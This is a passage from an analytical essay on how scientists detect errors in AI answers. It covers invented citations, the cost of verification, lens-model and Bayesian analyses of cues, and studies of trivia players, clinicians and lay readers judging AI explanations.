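The second column seems to count what the checklist added, since all ten experts had already noticed a misinterpretation unprompted and are unlikely to have changed their minds. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a wrong author, journal or date, without the checklist, and eight did with it. (The text of the paper names only five of those eight.) The answers were the same in both parts, so the invented details were there during the first reading. Only one of the ten had set out to check citations. Otherwise, experts found wrong citations by chance, as when one saw mistakes in their own name.

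Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts missed fake citations because they didn't know AI systems often invent them, and because checking bibliographic details is laborious in a timed session. Another reason may be that the answers were about the experts' own papers, so they didn't need the citations to find anything. In a literature search, a scientist wants to read the reference and will discover that it doesn't exist when she tries to open it, which is how the drug-development experts had learned about invented papers. Scientists therefore probably catch fake references more often in everyday use than the one-in-ten rate suggests.

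The detection rate of ten in ten for misinterpretations is probably too high, for a similar reason. A paper's author is the person best placed to notice that an AI has misread it. One expert worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would have no way of knowing that the answer left out an important section.

The checklist's effect is uncertain because the experts always used it second, after a free reading. Another free reading might also have turned up some new errors. It probably wouldn't have turned up as many invented citations, though, because only two more experts caught each of the other errors that almost everyone had missed at first, such as an ignored paper. A study could test the checklist's effect by giving half the experts a second free reading instead.

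The figures also show how many experts mentioned an error at least once, not what share of the errors they caught. Nobody made an independent list of the errors in the 120 answers, so the results leave out any that the experts missed both times. They also leave out false alarms. The checklist's question about invented citations could have made experts suspicious of genuine ones, making them stricter as well as more discerning.

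Mixtral was also a small model and is now old. The best models of late 2026 would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so the study is more useful for showing which errors people overlook than how many errors models make. All ten experts worked in science and engineering at one institution. They found the 34 questions tiring, so few scientists are likely to go through such a list for every answer.

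### What checking costs

The effort a check takes strongly affects whether an expert tests the conclusion herself or relies on something else. Very little effort was needed to check the result on the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem that an AI helped resolve in July 2026.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are formulas that send each point in a space to another point using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map must be reversible, which means that no two points can end up in the same place. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it:

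F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

There are two things to check. The first is that the determinant is constant, and a short calculation gives −2 everywhere. The second is that two points end up in the same place. Take the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is

(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

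The other two coordinates come to 0. The point (0, 0, −1/4) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't reversible and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the map "an extremely quick verification". He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force, because about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement. Mathematicians could test the result directly, so they didn't need to trust the AI or know how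 it had reasoned.

Scientists have no such shortcut for checking a literature synthesis. Suppose an AI draws 60 claims from 40 papers. Reading all the papers at an hour each takes a full working week and shows only whether they support the claims. To find out what the AI left out, the scientist has to search the literature herself.

She could instead check a random sample, but finding no errors in it would be only weak evidence that the other claims are correct. If 3 of the 60 claims are wrong and she checks 10, the chance that she misses all three is (50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58), or about 57%.

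In general, a check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches it × loss from acting on a wrong answer

Suppose that a wrong answer would waste 160 hours, about a month's work, and that checking always catches an error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves an average of 32 hours, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the average saving is 3.2 hours. Illingworth asks for the original source of any fact before repeating it, which takes him about two minutes and is worthwhile in both cases. A week of reading, or 40 hours, is worthwhile in neither, unless an error would do much more damage, as it might in a clinical trial. A sensible scientist therefore has less reason to check a more accurate AI, and will probably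 catch a smaller share of its errors.

Differences in the effort of checking could also explain which errors the Langley experts noticed. They could recognise a misinterpretation of their own paper from memory, but had to look up a citation's details to verify them. The reverse is true for someone reading about an unfamiliar paper, who can find out whether it exists in a minute or two but may have to read all of it to discover that the AI has misinterpreted it.

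The same check can take more effort for some people than for others. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites research in which analysts comfortable with code inspected the AI's code directly, while others preferred plain-language explanations or went back to the data. It also cites a study of 21 programmers who spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions.

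Even so, scientists seem to save time overall. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science*, and respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey came from Google, which sells AI, and people may not be good at estimating how much time they save. If the respondents are right, AI has sped up producing answers more than checking them.

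### What experts want an explanation to contain

When a conclusion is impractical to check, an expert can still read the explanation and judge whether it considers the right things. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) tried to list those things for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. The tasks include classifying supernovae, recognising emotions in text and predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours.

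The researchers worked with five surgeons and clinicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature. The experts removed what was wrong or irrelevant, added what was missing and revised the list until they agreed on it. One sepsis criterion is that patients over 65 are more susceptible to rapid progression. Clinicians also give much more weight to a high temperature than to the patient's demeanour, so an explanation that mentions only demeanour would look poor to them even if the prediction was right.

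Havaldar and colleagues call this property expert alignment and score it with a language model. The model splits an explanation into claims and compares them with the experts' criteria. A claim scores 1 if it belongs to a group that fully captures a criterion, 0.5 if the match is partial and 0 if it is irrelevant or unsupported. The explanation's score is the average of its claims' scores. Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction makes four claims. One correctly uses the patient's age (1), one refers vaguely to a temperature (0.5), one describes a calm manner (0) and one repeats the prediction (0). The explanation scores 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. Padding lowers the score, which reflects the experts' preference for short, informative explanations.

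Expert alignment measures whether reasoning steps are relevant, which is one part of reasoning quality and is separate from correctness. For example, the claim that a patient is not at risk of sepsis because they are 37 gets full marks for using age the way a clinician would, even if the patient develops sepsis that night. Models did perform better when they reasoned over several of the experts' criteria, so checking for those criteria can help an expert judge whether an answer is correct.

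The lists may not fully match what experts would have asked for if they had written them from scratch, because they were editing an AI's draft. Havaldar and colleagues found that experts largely agreed with the scores, but didn't test whether they were more willing to believe or use the answers that scored well. Experts in the same field can also want different things. Some of the Langley scientists wanted full technical detail, while others criticised the same amount of detail as verbose.

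## Which features of an answer signal correctness, and which ones people act on

An expert who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by cues such as a coherent argument, a quotation or a citation. Her accuracy depends on whether those cues predict that an answer is right, and on whether she gives the most weight to the best predictors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built a model of judgement around this distinction in the 1950s. Psychologists call it the lens model because the judge sees the truth only through the cues.

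### The lens model

In the lens model, a cue's validity is how well it predicts the truth, and its utilisation is how much the judge's verdicts depend on it. Achievement is how closely her verdicts match the truth. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which applies the model to organisations and language models, writes a judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Here J is the judgement, each C is a cue and each β is the weight the judge gives that cue. A researcher collects many judgements, estimates the weights, and compares them with the weights that would best predict the truth.

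Suppose coherence correlates 0.5 with correctness, quotations correlate only 0.1 with it, and the two cues are uncorrelated with each other. If nothing else links a reader's verdicts to the truth, her achievement is the sum of each cue's validity times her use of it. A reader whose verdicts correlate 0.1 with coherence and 0.5 with quotations achieves 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10. If she swapped the two weights, giving more attention to the better cue but no more attention overall, she would achieve 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26.

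*Whose Alignment?* cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that human judges systematically misweight cues. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers have to infer a person's use of cues from her judgements. It also mentions a distinction from research on personality judgement, between detecting a cue and using it. The Langley scientists who overlooked invented citation details mostly hadn't looked at the citations, which is a failure of detection. A scientist who notices a wrong page number and disregards it has failed to use the cue. A tool that highlights citations would help only with failures of detection.

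### When sound-looking reasoning is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the validity of a cue in a form that a reader can use. In terms of odds, it is

odds of a right answer after seeing the cue = odds before × (how often right answers show the cue ÷ how often wrong answers show it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of an AI's answers are right, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that the reasoning looks sound in 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 30, or 3, and the new odds are 1.5 × 3, or 4.5. The probability that an answer with sound-looking reasoning is right is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%.

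If the reasoning looks sound in 80% of the wrong answers instead, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the probability is only about 63%, even though the right answers haven't changed. The reader learns almost nothing from sound-looking reasoning because wrong answers have it nearly as often as right ones.

| Wrong answers that look sound | Right answers that look sound | Chance of being right if the reasoning looks sound | Chance of being right if it looks faulty |
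|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 80% | 90% | 63% | 43% |

In the last column, where most wrong answers look sound, a good-looking argument raises the probability that the answer is correct by only 3 points, from 60% to 63%, but a bad-looking one lowers it by 17 points. An expert reading a fluent AI's answers may therefore learn more from the occasional argument that looks bad than from the many that look sound.

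The AI's overall accuracy matters as well. If an AI is right 98% of the time and the rates in the first row still apply, 87.5% of its answers with faulty-looking reasoning are correct. An expert who rejected all of those answers would reject seven correct ones for every wrong one.

How well an answer's reasoning signals correctness depends on the reader's ability to spot errors. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, every wrong answer had an error in its reasoning and most right answers had none. A reader who caught every error would have found the reasoning behind every wrong answer unsound, while one who missed most of the errors would have found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones. The same text can therefore give a specialist strong evidence of whether an answer is correct but give someone from a neighbouring field almost none.

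*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a study of AI models acting as judges, argues that a judge who can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess its reasoning reliably, because that means verifying many steps instead of one conclusion. This seems too pessimistic for people, at least in mathematics. A physicist who doesn't know the value of an integral may still be able to follow each line of its derivation. The argument is more convincing where the steps are factual claims, as in much of biology, because someone who doesn't know enough to judge the conclusion often doesn't know enough to judge the premises either.

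### Convincing wrong answers

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use the same formula to argue more generally that, because genuine results nearly always look convincing, the value of a convincing appearance as evidence depends almost entirely on how often false results look convincing too. They think generative AI raises that rate by design. Developers train language models to produce text that people find plausible, then train them further on what evaluators like. Unless developers also build verification into the training, nothing in it directly requires the text to be true.

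Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from her brain activity. The image generators in this software produce realistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes very little. They suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. They then consider a different test of the same pictures, in which someone has to pick out the image the person saw from 100 candidates, using only the reconstruction. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90.

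"Phantom evidence" is the gap between how surprising a convincing result seems and how surprising it actually is. In one illustration, an observer assumes that a false result would look this good one time in a million, but the generator produces false results this good one time in 50. She therefore overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Better prose or sharper images widen the gap because they make the result seem less likely to be a fluke without adding any information about the target.

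A convincing argument is also weaker evidence of correctness when it has been picked from several attempts. Suppose a scientist asks an AI the same question three times and keeps the reply with the most convincing argument. If the AI is wrong every time, and each wrong reply has an independent 30% chance of looking sound, the chance that at least one looks sound is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the AI gets the question right, at least one reply will almost always look sound. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 3 to about 1.5, and the probability that the chosen answer is right from 82% to about 70%. She would do better to check whether the three conclusions agree.

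*Phantom Evidence* is a theoretical paper, and most of its numbers are illustrative. To measure how convincing experts find wrong AI answers, researchers have to show them some. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, four medical experts rated the coherence of explanations for questions the models had got wrong. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the same ratings for right answers.

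In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI solutions to problems about digital logic circuits. No model matched the official solution on seven of the problems, and in 68% of their judgements on those seven, students called an incorrect response correct. The paper attributes this to the plausibility of the explanations, but it didn't vary plausibility, and the students may have found the problems hard. They were also choosing which model was right, which may have encouraged them to assume that one was.

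Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared cues more directly by showing participants two responses to the same query, one objectively better, and asking which was more trustworthy. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Participants then saw the pair again with an added explanation. Naming the sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and participants largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. This suggests that readers use different cues for different kinds of questions, though the participants weren't scientists judging work in their own field.

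### Reasoning like an expert and reaching the right verdict

Experts may also judge an argument by whether it resembles the one they would have made. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) test that cue in *Beyond Verdicts*, although no experts rated the answers. They used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real study it cited. A reviewer from the fact-checking site HealthFeedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The researchers gave the claims and studies to three AI models and asked for a verdict and an explanation.

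The researchers then used GPT-5 to break each explanation into arguments. Each argument consisted of facts about the study, a premise that exposes the misrepresentation, and the name of the fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. An argument matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and its parts meant roughly the same thing. If it didn't match, the researchers checked whether the study supported it and it was relevant and sufficient to justify the verdict.

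These are the results when the models had the full study and detailed instructions. The last column covers only explanations with the right verdict.

| Model | False claims rejected | Claims with reasoning that matched the expert's | Arguments that matched or were otherwise valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 32.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 15.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 8.3% | 86.9% |

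GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B were about equally good at verdicts here, but GPT-5 matched the experts' reasoning twice as often. When the models had evidence to read, Qwen had the best verdicts overall, and it rejected 77.0% of the claims when it saw only selected passages. Claude Opus 4.7 usually failed to reject the false claims, but its arguments were the most likely to be valid when it did. Models that reasoned more like the experts, or whose arguments were more often valid when they rejected a claim, did not reliably get more verdicts right.

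An expert who distrusts an answer because she would have argued differently will also reject many good arguments. Among arguments that didn't match the expert's, about 77% of GPT-5's and about 85% of Claude's were still valid by the study's criteria. A claim can misrepresent a study in several ways, and a reviewer may mention only one.

The comparison has serious limits. All 84 claims were false, so a model that tends to reject everything would score well without reading anything. All three models rejected more of the claims (between 77% and 85%) when they had no study to read. The three models whose arguments were under review also judged relevance and sufficiency, and one author, who knew which model had written each argument, did the final check against the studies. Ghafoor and colleagues describe gaps of a few percentage points as indicative only.

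Expert ratings of reasoning are a useful but limited signal of correctness. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compared experts' ratings of medical reasoning with the accuracy of the models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.44, which means the ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

### A trivia tournament with 57 features

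The most detailed evidence on which cues people use comes from trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games, each time with two AI teammates chosen from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built these agents from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and players knew them only by nicknames. The question writers aimed for questions that neither people nor AIs would find easy alone.

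For each part of a bonus question, the team agreed on an answer before seeing any AI output. The players then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI, and gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 of these adoption decisions. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have scored 77.6%, so the players did more than choose between the AIs' answers. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had started with.

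To find out what made an explanation persuasive, the researchers measured 57 features of each one. A program computed 49 of them, including length, readability and the presence of quotation marks. GPT-4o scored the other eight, including coherence and whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how accurately each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and, separately, which of two AIs' answers the players chose.

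| Feature of the explanation | Accuracy in predicting a right answer | Accuracy in predicting the players' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | 76% | Near chance |
| Grounding in evidence (citing specific clues) | 74% | Weak, but among the best predictors |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 72% | Near chance |
| Contains quotation marks | Weak | 70% |
| Similar in meaning to the question | Weak | 66% |
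| Shares words with the question | Weak | 63% |

In lens model terms, the weight players gave each feature didn't match its validity, meaning how well it predicted correctness. The features that best predicted a correct answer had little connection with players' choices, and the best predictors of those choices were weak predictors of correctness. Only grounding in evidence ranked near the top for both.

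Across the tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, an AI called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players, with 95% confidence. A second AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation drew on the text of the question. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right.

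The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. About 59% of the AIs' answers were right, so a rule that called every answer right would be 59% accurate, and coherence improves on that by about 13 points. Guessing would correctly predict a choice between two answers 50% of the time, so quotation marks improve on chance by 20 points. In the appendix, the features that GPT-4o scored predicted choices with only 44% to 58% accuracy. Grounding in evidence is one of those features, so it probably influenced the players only modestly, even though it is on both lists.

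#### Agreement, errors and learning

Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced the players. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it or stayed with it so reliably that they missed only 0.7% of their chances to correct a mistake. Teams changed their answers 68% of the time on average, but 82% of the time when the AIs agreed on a right answer and 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed.

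Agreement was most harmful when one AI backed the players' own mistake. There were 31 cases in which a team started with a wrong answer, one AI repeated it and the other AI had the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of them, against 2.0% of the other cases. Those 31 cases account for about half of all the under-reliance in the study. When teams were confident in the wrong answer, they kept it 81% of the time, though that is based on only 21 cases. The reverse error was more common when the players stood alone. If neither AI backed a team's right answer, the team gave it up in 12.9% of 62 cases, compared with 1.7% overall. (The totals that the paper gives for initially right and initially wrong answers add up to more than 1,440, so these counts are approximate.)

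The overall rates of 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance overstate how well the players did. The 3.9% counts only teams that kept a wrong answer, not teams that replaced it with an AI's incorrect suggestion. When players didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to believe, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time.

Players improved with practice. Over the rounds, the rate at which they picked the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%, and the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. They also learned which agents to pick as teammates, though they started with no information about past performance. Their decisions about when to let an AI answer on its own improved less consistently. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AIs, but 73% of the mutings came later than ideal. A single glaring mistake could be enough for a team to mute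 an AI immediately, as happened when one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was Christ.

The rounds had different themes, so some of the improvement may reflect easier questions. The larger difficulty in applying the result to science is that scientists get less feedback. A trivia player finds out within seconds whether an AI was right, dozens of times in an afternoon. A scientist who accepts an AI's account of a mechanism may wait months to find out, or never find out, and so has far fewer chances to learn which cues to trust.

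### Whether people really ignore good reasoning

It is tempting to conclude that experts fall for quotations and overlook sound reasoning. The trivia data support a weaker claim.

GPT-4o scored the features that best predicted correctness, and it could probably answer many of the questions itself. It may therefore have rated explanations of right answers as showing a better understanding of the question, whatever the quality of the text. Some of the 76% could then reflect GPT-4o's own knowledge, which the players had no access to. AI ratings can also differ a lot from experts'. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three AI models rated research ideas on the same scale as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. Rating a research idea is different from rating an explanation, but the result is a reason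 to have experts score reasoning quality themselves.

The data are also correlational. Nobody tested whether adding a quotation to an otherwise identical explanation made more players believe it. Agents that quoted the question may have differed from the others in many ways, including how plausible their answers were. With 57 features and a 5% significance threshold, about three would pass by chance for each outcome.

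The players rarely mentioned explanations. An author with trivia experience watched recordings of the games and noted what teams cited when they revised an answer. The analysis covered 682 revisions in which the players had a real choice and at least one candidate answer was right. Teams followed agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these revisions and relied on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They cited an explanation in only 4.4% (about 30 revisions) and a confidence score in 2.2%. Following a confidence score led to a right answer just over half the time.

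People don't always say, or know, what influenced them, so explanations may have mattered more than 4.4% suggests. But the figures also fit well with the possibility that players often recognised a right answer they hadn't been able to recall, and chose it with little regard for its explanation. If so, their choices are weak evidence of how they judge reasoning. Scientists can also recognise a right answer when an AI reminds them of something they know, but not when the conclusion is new to them.

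Quotations also mean something different in science than in trivia. The clues in a trivia question are the evidence for its answer, so players who looked for quotation marks in an explanation were using a rough but reasonable shortcut. A scientific question seldom contains the evidence for its answer, so the equivalent cue is a passage or measurement from a source, and a scientist has to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

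Finally, the players were trivia experts working in teams under time pressure, and the AIs were far weaker than those of late 2026. The study shows that skilled people can give weight to cues that barely predict correctness, but it can't show how much weight a chemist gives to the reasoning in a chemistry answer.

### Clinicians who rated reasoning, accuracy and trust

No published study seems to have had research scientists rate the reasoning, the correctness and their trust separately for many AI answers in their own field. That would be the direct way to find out which features signal correctness and which ones scientists act on. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies and proposed QUEST, a system that rates quality of information, reasoning and trust separately.

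In *Four general‐purpose large language models* (Pujol, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), three knee surgeons who co-wrote the paper rated four AI models' answers to 20 questions about knee replacement. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The reference answers came from an international meeting of 500 specialists.

Surgeons tended to trust the answers they considered accurate, but the correlation between accuracy and trust was 0.46, far from perfect. Reasoning scores couldn't explain differences in trust because they hardly varied. Three of the four models received a perfect 5 for logical reasoning on every answer, and the fourth averaged 4.97. The surgeons may still have cared about reasoning, and might have distrusted an incoherent answer if they had seen one.

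The surgeons' favourites didn't match their ratings either. Gemini 2.5 had the highest average scores for both accuracy and trust, but the surgeons most often picked Claude 4's answer as the best (46.7% of the time). All three surgeons agreed on the best answer to only one of the 20 questions.

Reasoning ratings varied more in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues, 2026). Five clinicians with at least 15 years' experience rated answers from five AI systems to ten questions about bone stress injuries, such as runners' stress fractures. The table gives the median ratings, out of 5.

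| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Reasoning | Clarity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Copilot | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Trust and reasoning differed significantly between the systems, while the difference in accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). This is weak evidence that trust follows reasoning, and reasoning doesn't explain the differences in trust well. The clinicians trusted ChatGPT-5 significantly more than Claude 4, although the two had the same medians for accuracy, completeness and reasoning. The clearest difference between them was that Claude's answers were harder to read. Gandini and colleagues suggest that structure, language and expressed certainty may influence trust.

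*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* found that better reasoning didn't bring more trust. Three senior orthopaedic specialists scored the models' explanations of their assessments of patients with low back pain. ChatGPT 5.1 had a higher average score than DeepSeek V3.2 for understanding and reasoning (4.55 against 4.14), but the models' trust and satisfaction scores were almost the same, at 3.88 and 3.96.

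Clinicians can distinguish good reasoning from a correct answer. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians assessed AI predictions, based on discharge notes, of whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. On average, they rated the reasoning 3.93, accuracy and safety 2.80, and clarity and usefulness 3.13. The usefulness rating was closer to the accuracy rating, which might mean that accuracy matters more than reasoning to whether clinicians would use an answer. But all three ratings rose and fell together across the study's four tasks, so the averages can't separate their effects.

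Experts also agree less about trust than about whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, four senior surgeons rated advice on preventing surgical infections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.87 on the recommendations, 0.79 on the rationales and 0.62 on trust. Trust therefore seems to depend partly on the reader, which a study with three or four raters can't investigate.

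These clinicians rated accuracy themselves, so the correlation of 0.46 is between trust and perceived correctness. Most of the questions came from published guidelines or consensus statements, so a specialist could compare the AI's conclusion with a position she already knew. Researchers often can't do this, because open research questions have no consensus answer, and the argument may affect their trust much more. Nobody seems to have directly measured how scientists weigh reasoning against correctness in that situation.

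## How showing the reasoning changes acceptance of right and wrong answers

Researchers can test whether good reasoning makes people trust an answer by varying the reasoning at random and comparing how many right and wrong answers people accept. The researchers who collected the clinicians' ratings didn't vary the reasoning, so we can't tell from those ratings whether good reasoning made anyone trust an answer. The participants in all the experiments below came from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Few of them would have been experts on what they read, so the results apply best to scientists reading outside their own specialty.

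### Exam problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow a scientific argument but couldn't verify its conclusion, so they recruited high school graduates. Each participant got eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. About 25 people saw only the AI's answers. Four other groups of the same size each saw the answers with one addition, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

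| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so readers who saw them were better at telling the two apart. Discrimination (d′) was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust and that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination. Palod and colleagues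 attribute the poor result for the answer alone to readers' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made knowledge about equal across the groups.

Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could explain much of the difference between groups. The 7-point fall in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations is about one standard error, and the 15-point rise in right answers accepted with traces is a little over two. Even that rise is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each person made several judgements and the study compared four kinds of explanation with the answer alone. The one-sided explanation fits persuasion best, since acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose. No group did well, as even the best two judged only 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

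The explanations seemed to help only when readers didn't already know how to solve the problem. On problems people thought they might solve with more time, the share of answers they judged correctly rose from 47.4% with the answer alone to 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation. On problems they said they couldn't solve, it rose from 46.7% to 58.9% and 56.7%, respectively. On problems they said they could answer immediately, it fell from 80.0% to 63.6% and 61.5%, though the groups for these problems were probably small.

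Readers were also poor at judging where an explanation came from. A different model wrote the one-sided explanation after the answer had been produced, yet readers said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

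### Arguments on both sides

One reason an explanation might persuade people of a wrong answer is that it leaves out the case against that answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Sixteen people saw only the claims. The others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a one-sided explanation by GPT-3.5, a two-sided explanation, or both the passages and the one-sided explanation. The one-sided explanations were right about 78% of the claims.

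| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

Giving both sides made people much less likely to follow the AI into an error, but it also made them lose right answers that they would otherwise have accepted. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of claims it gets right, the two kinds of explanation produce equal accuracy when

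0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. Two-sided explanations therefore produce more correct judgements only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, assuming that people react to each explanation in the same way whatever the AI's record. With an AI that is nearly always right, they make sense only where accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

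The objections also have to be informative. One of Palod and colleagues' problems was an integral that the AI had correctly evaluated as π²/4 − 2. The case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate integral, but didn't identify any in the AI's solution. A reader who can do the integral will see that there is no real objection, but one who can't is left with a vague doubt that she would have about any answer.

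GPT-3.5 often defended false positions badly, which helped readers. About 27% of the reasons they gave for their judgements were that the explanations for and against a claim had reached the same verdict. When GPT-3.5 defended a falsehood well, readers had little basis for choosing between the explanations. For example, one explanation supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, while the other said he ranked fifth. Fifth was correct, but nothing in the text showed which explanation was wrong. A stronger model would probably argue the wrong side more convincingly, which would make two-sided explanations less useful to readers who can't check the facts.

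### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| What Theta provided | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
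|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

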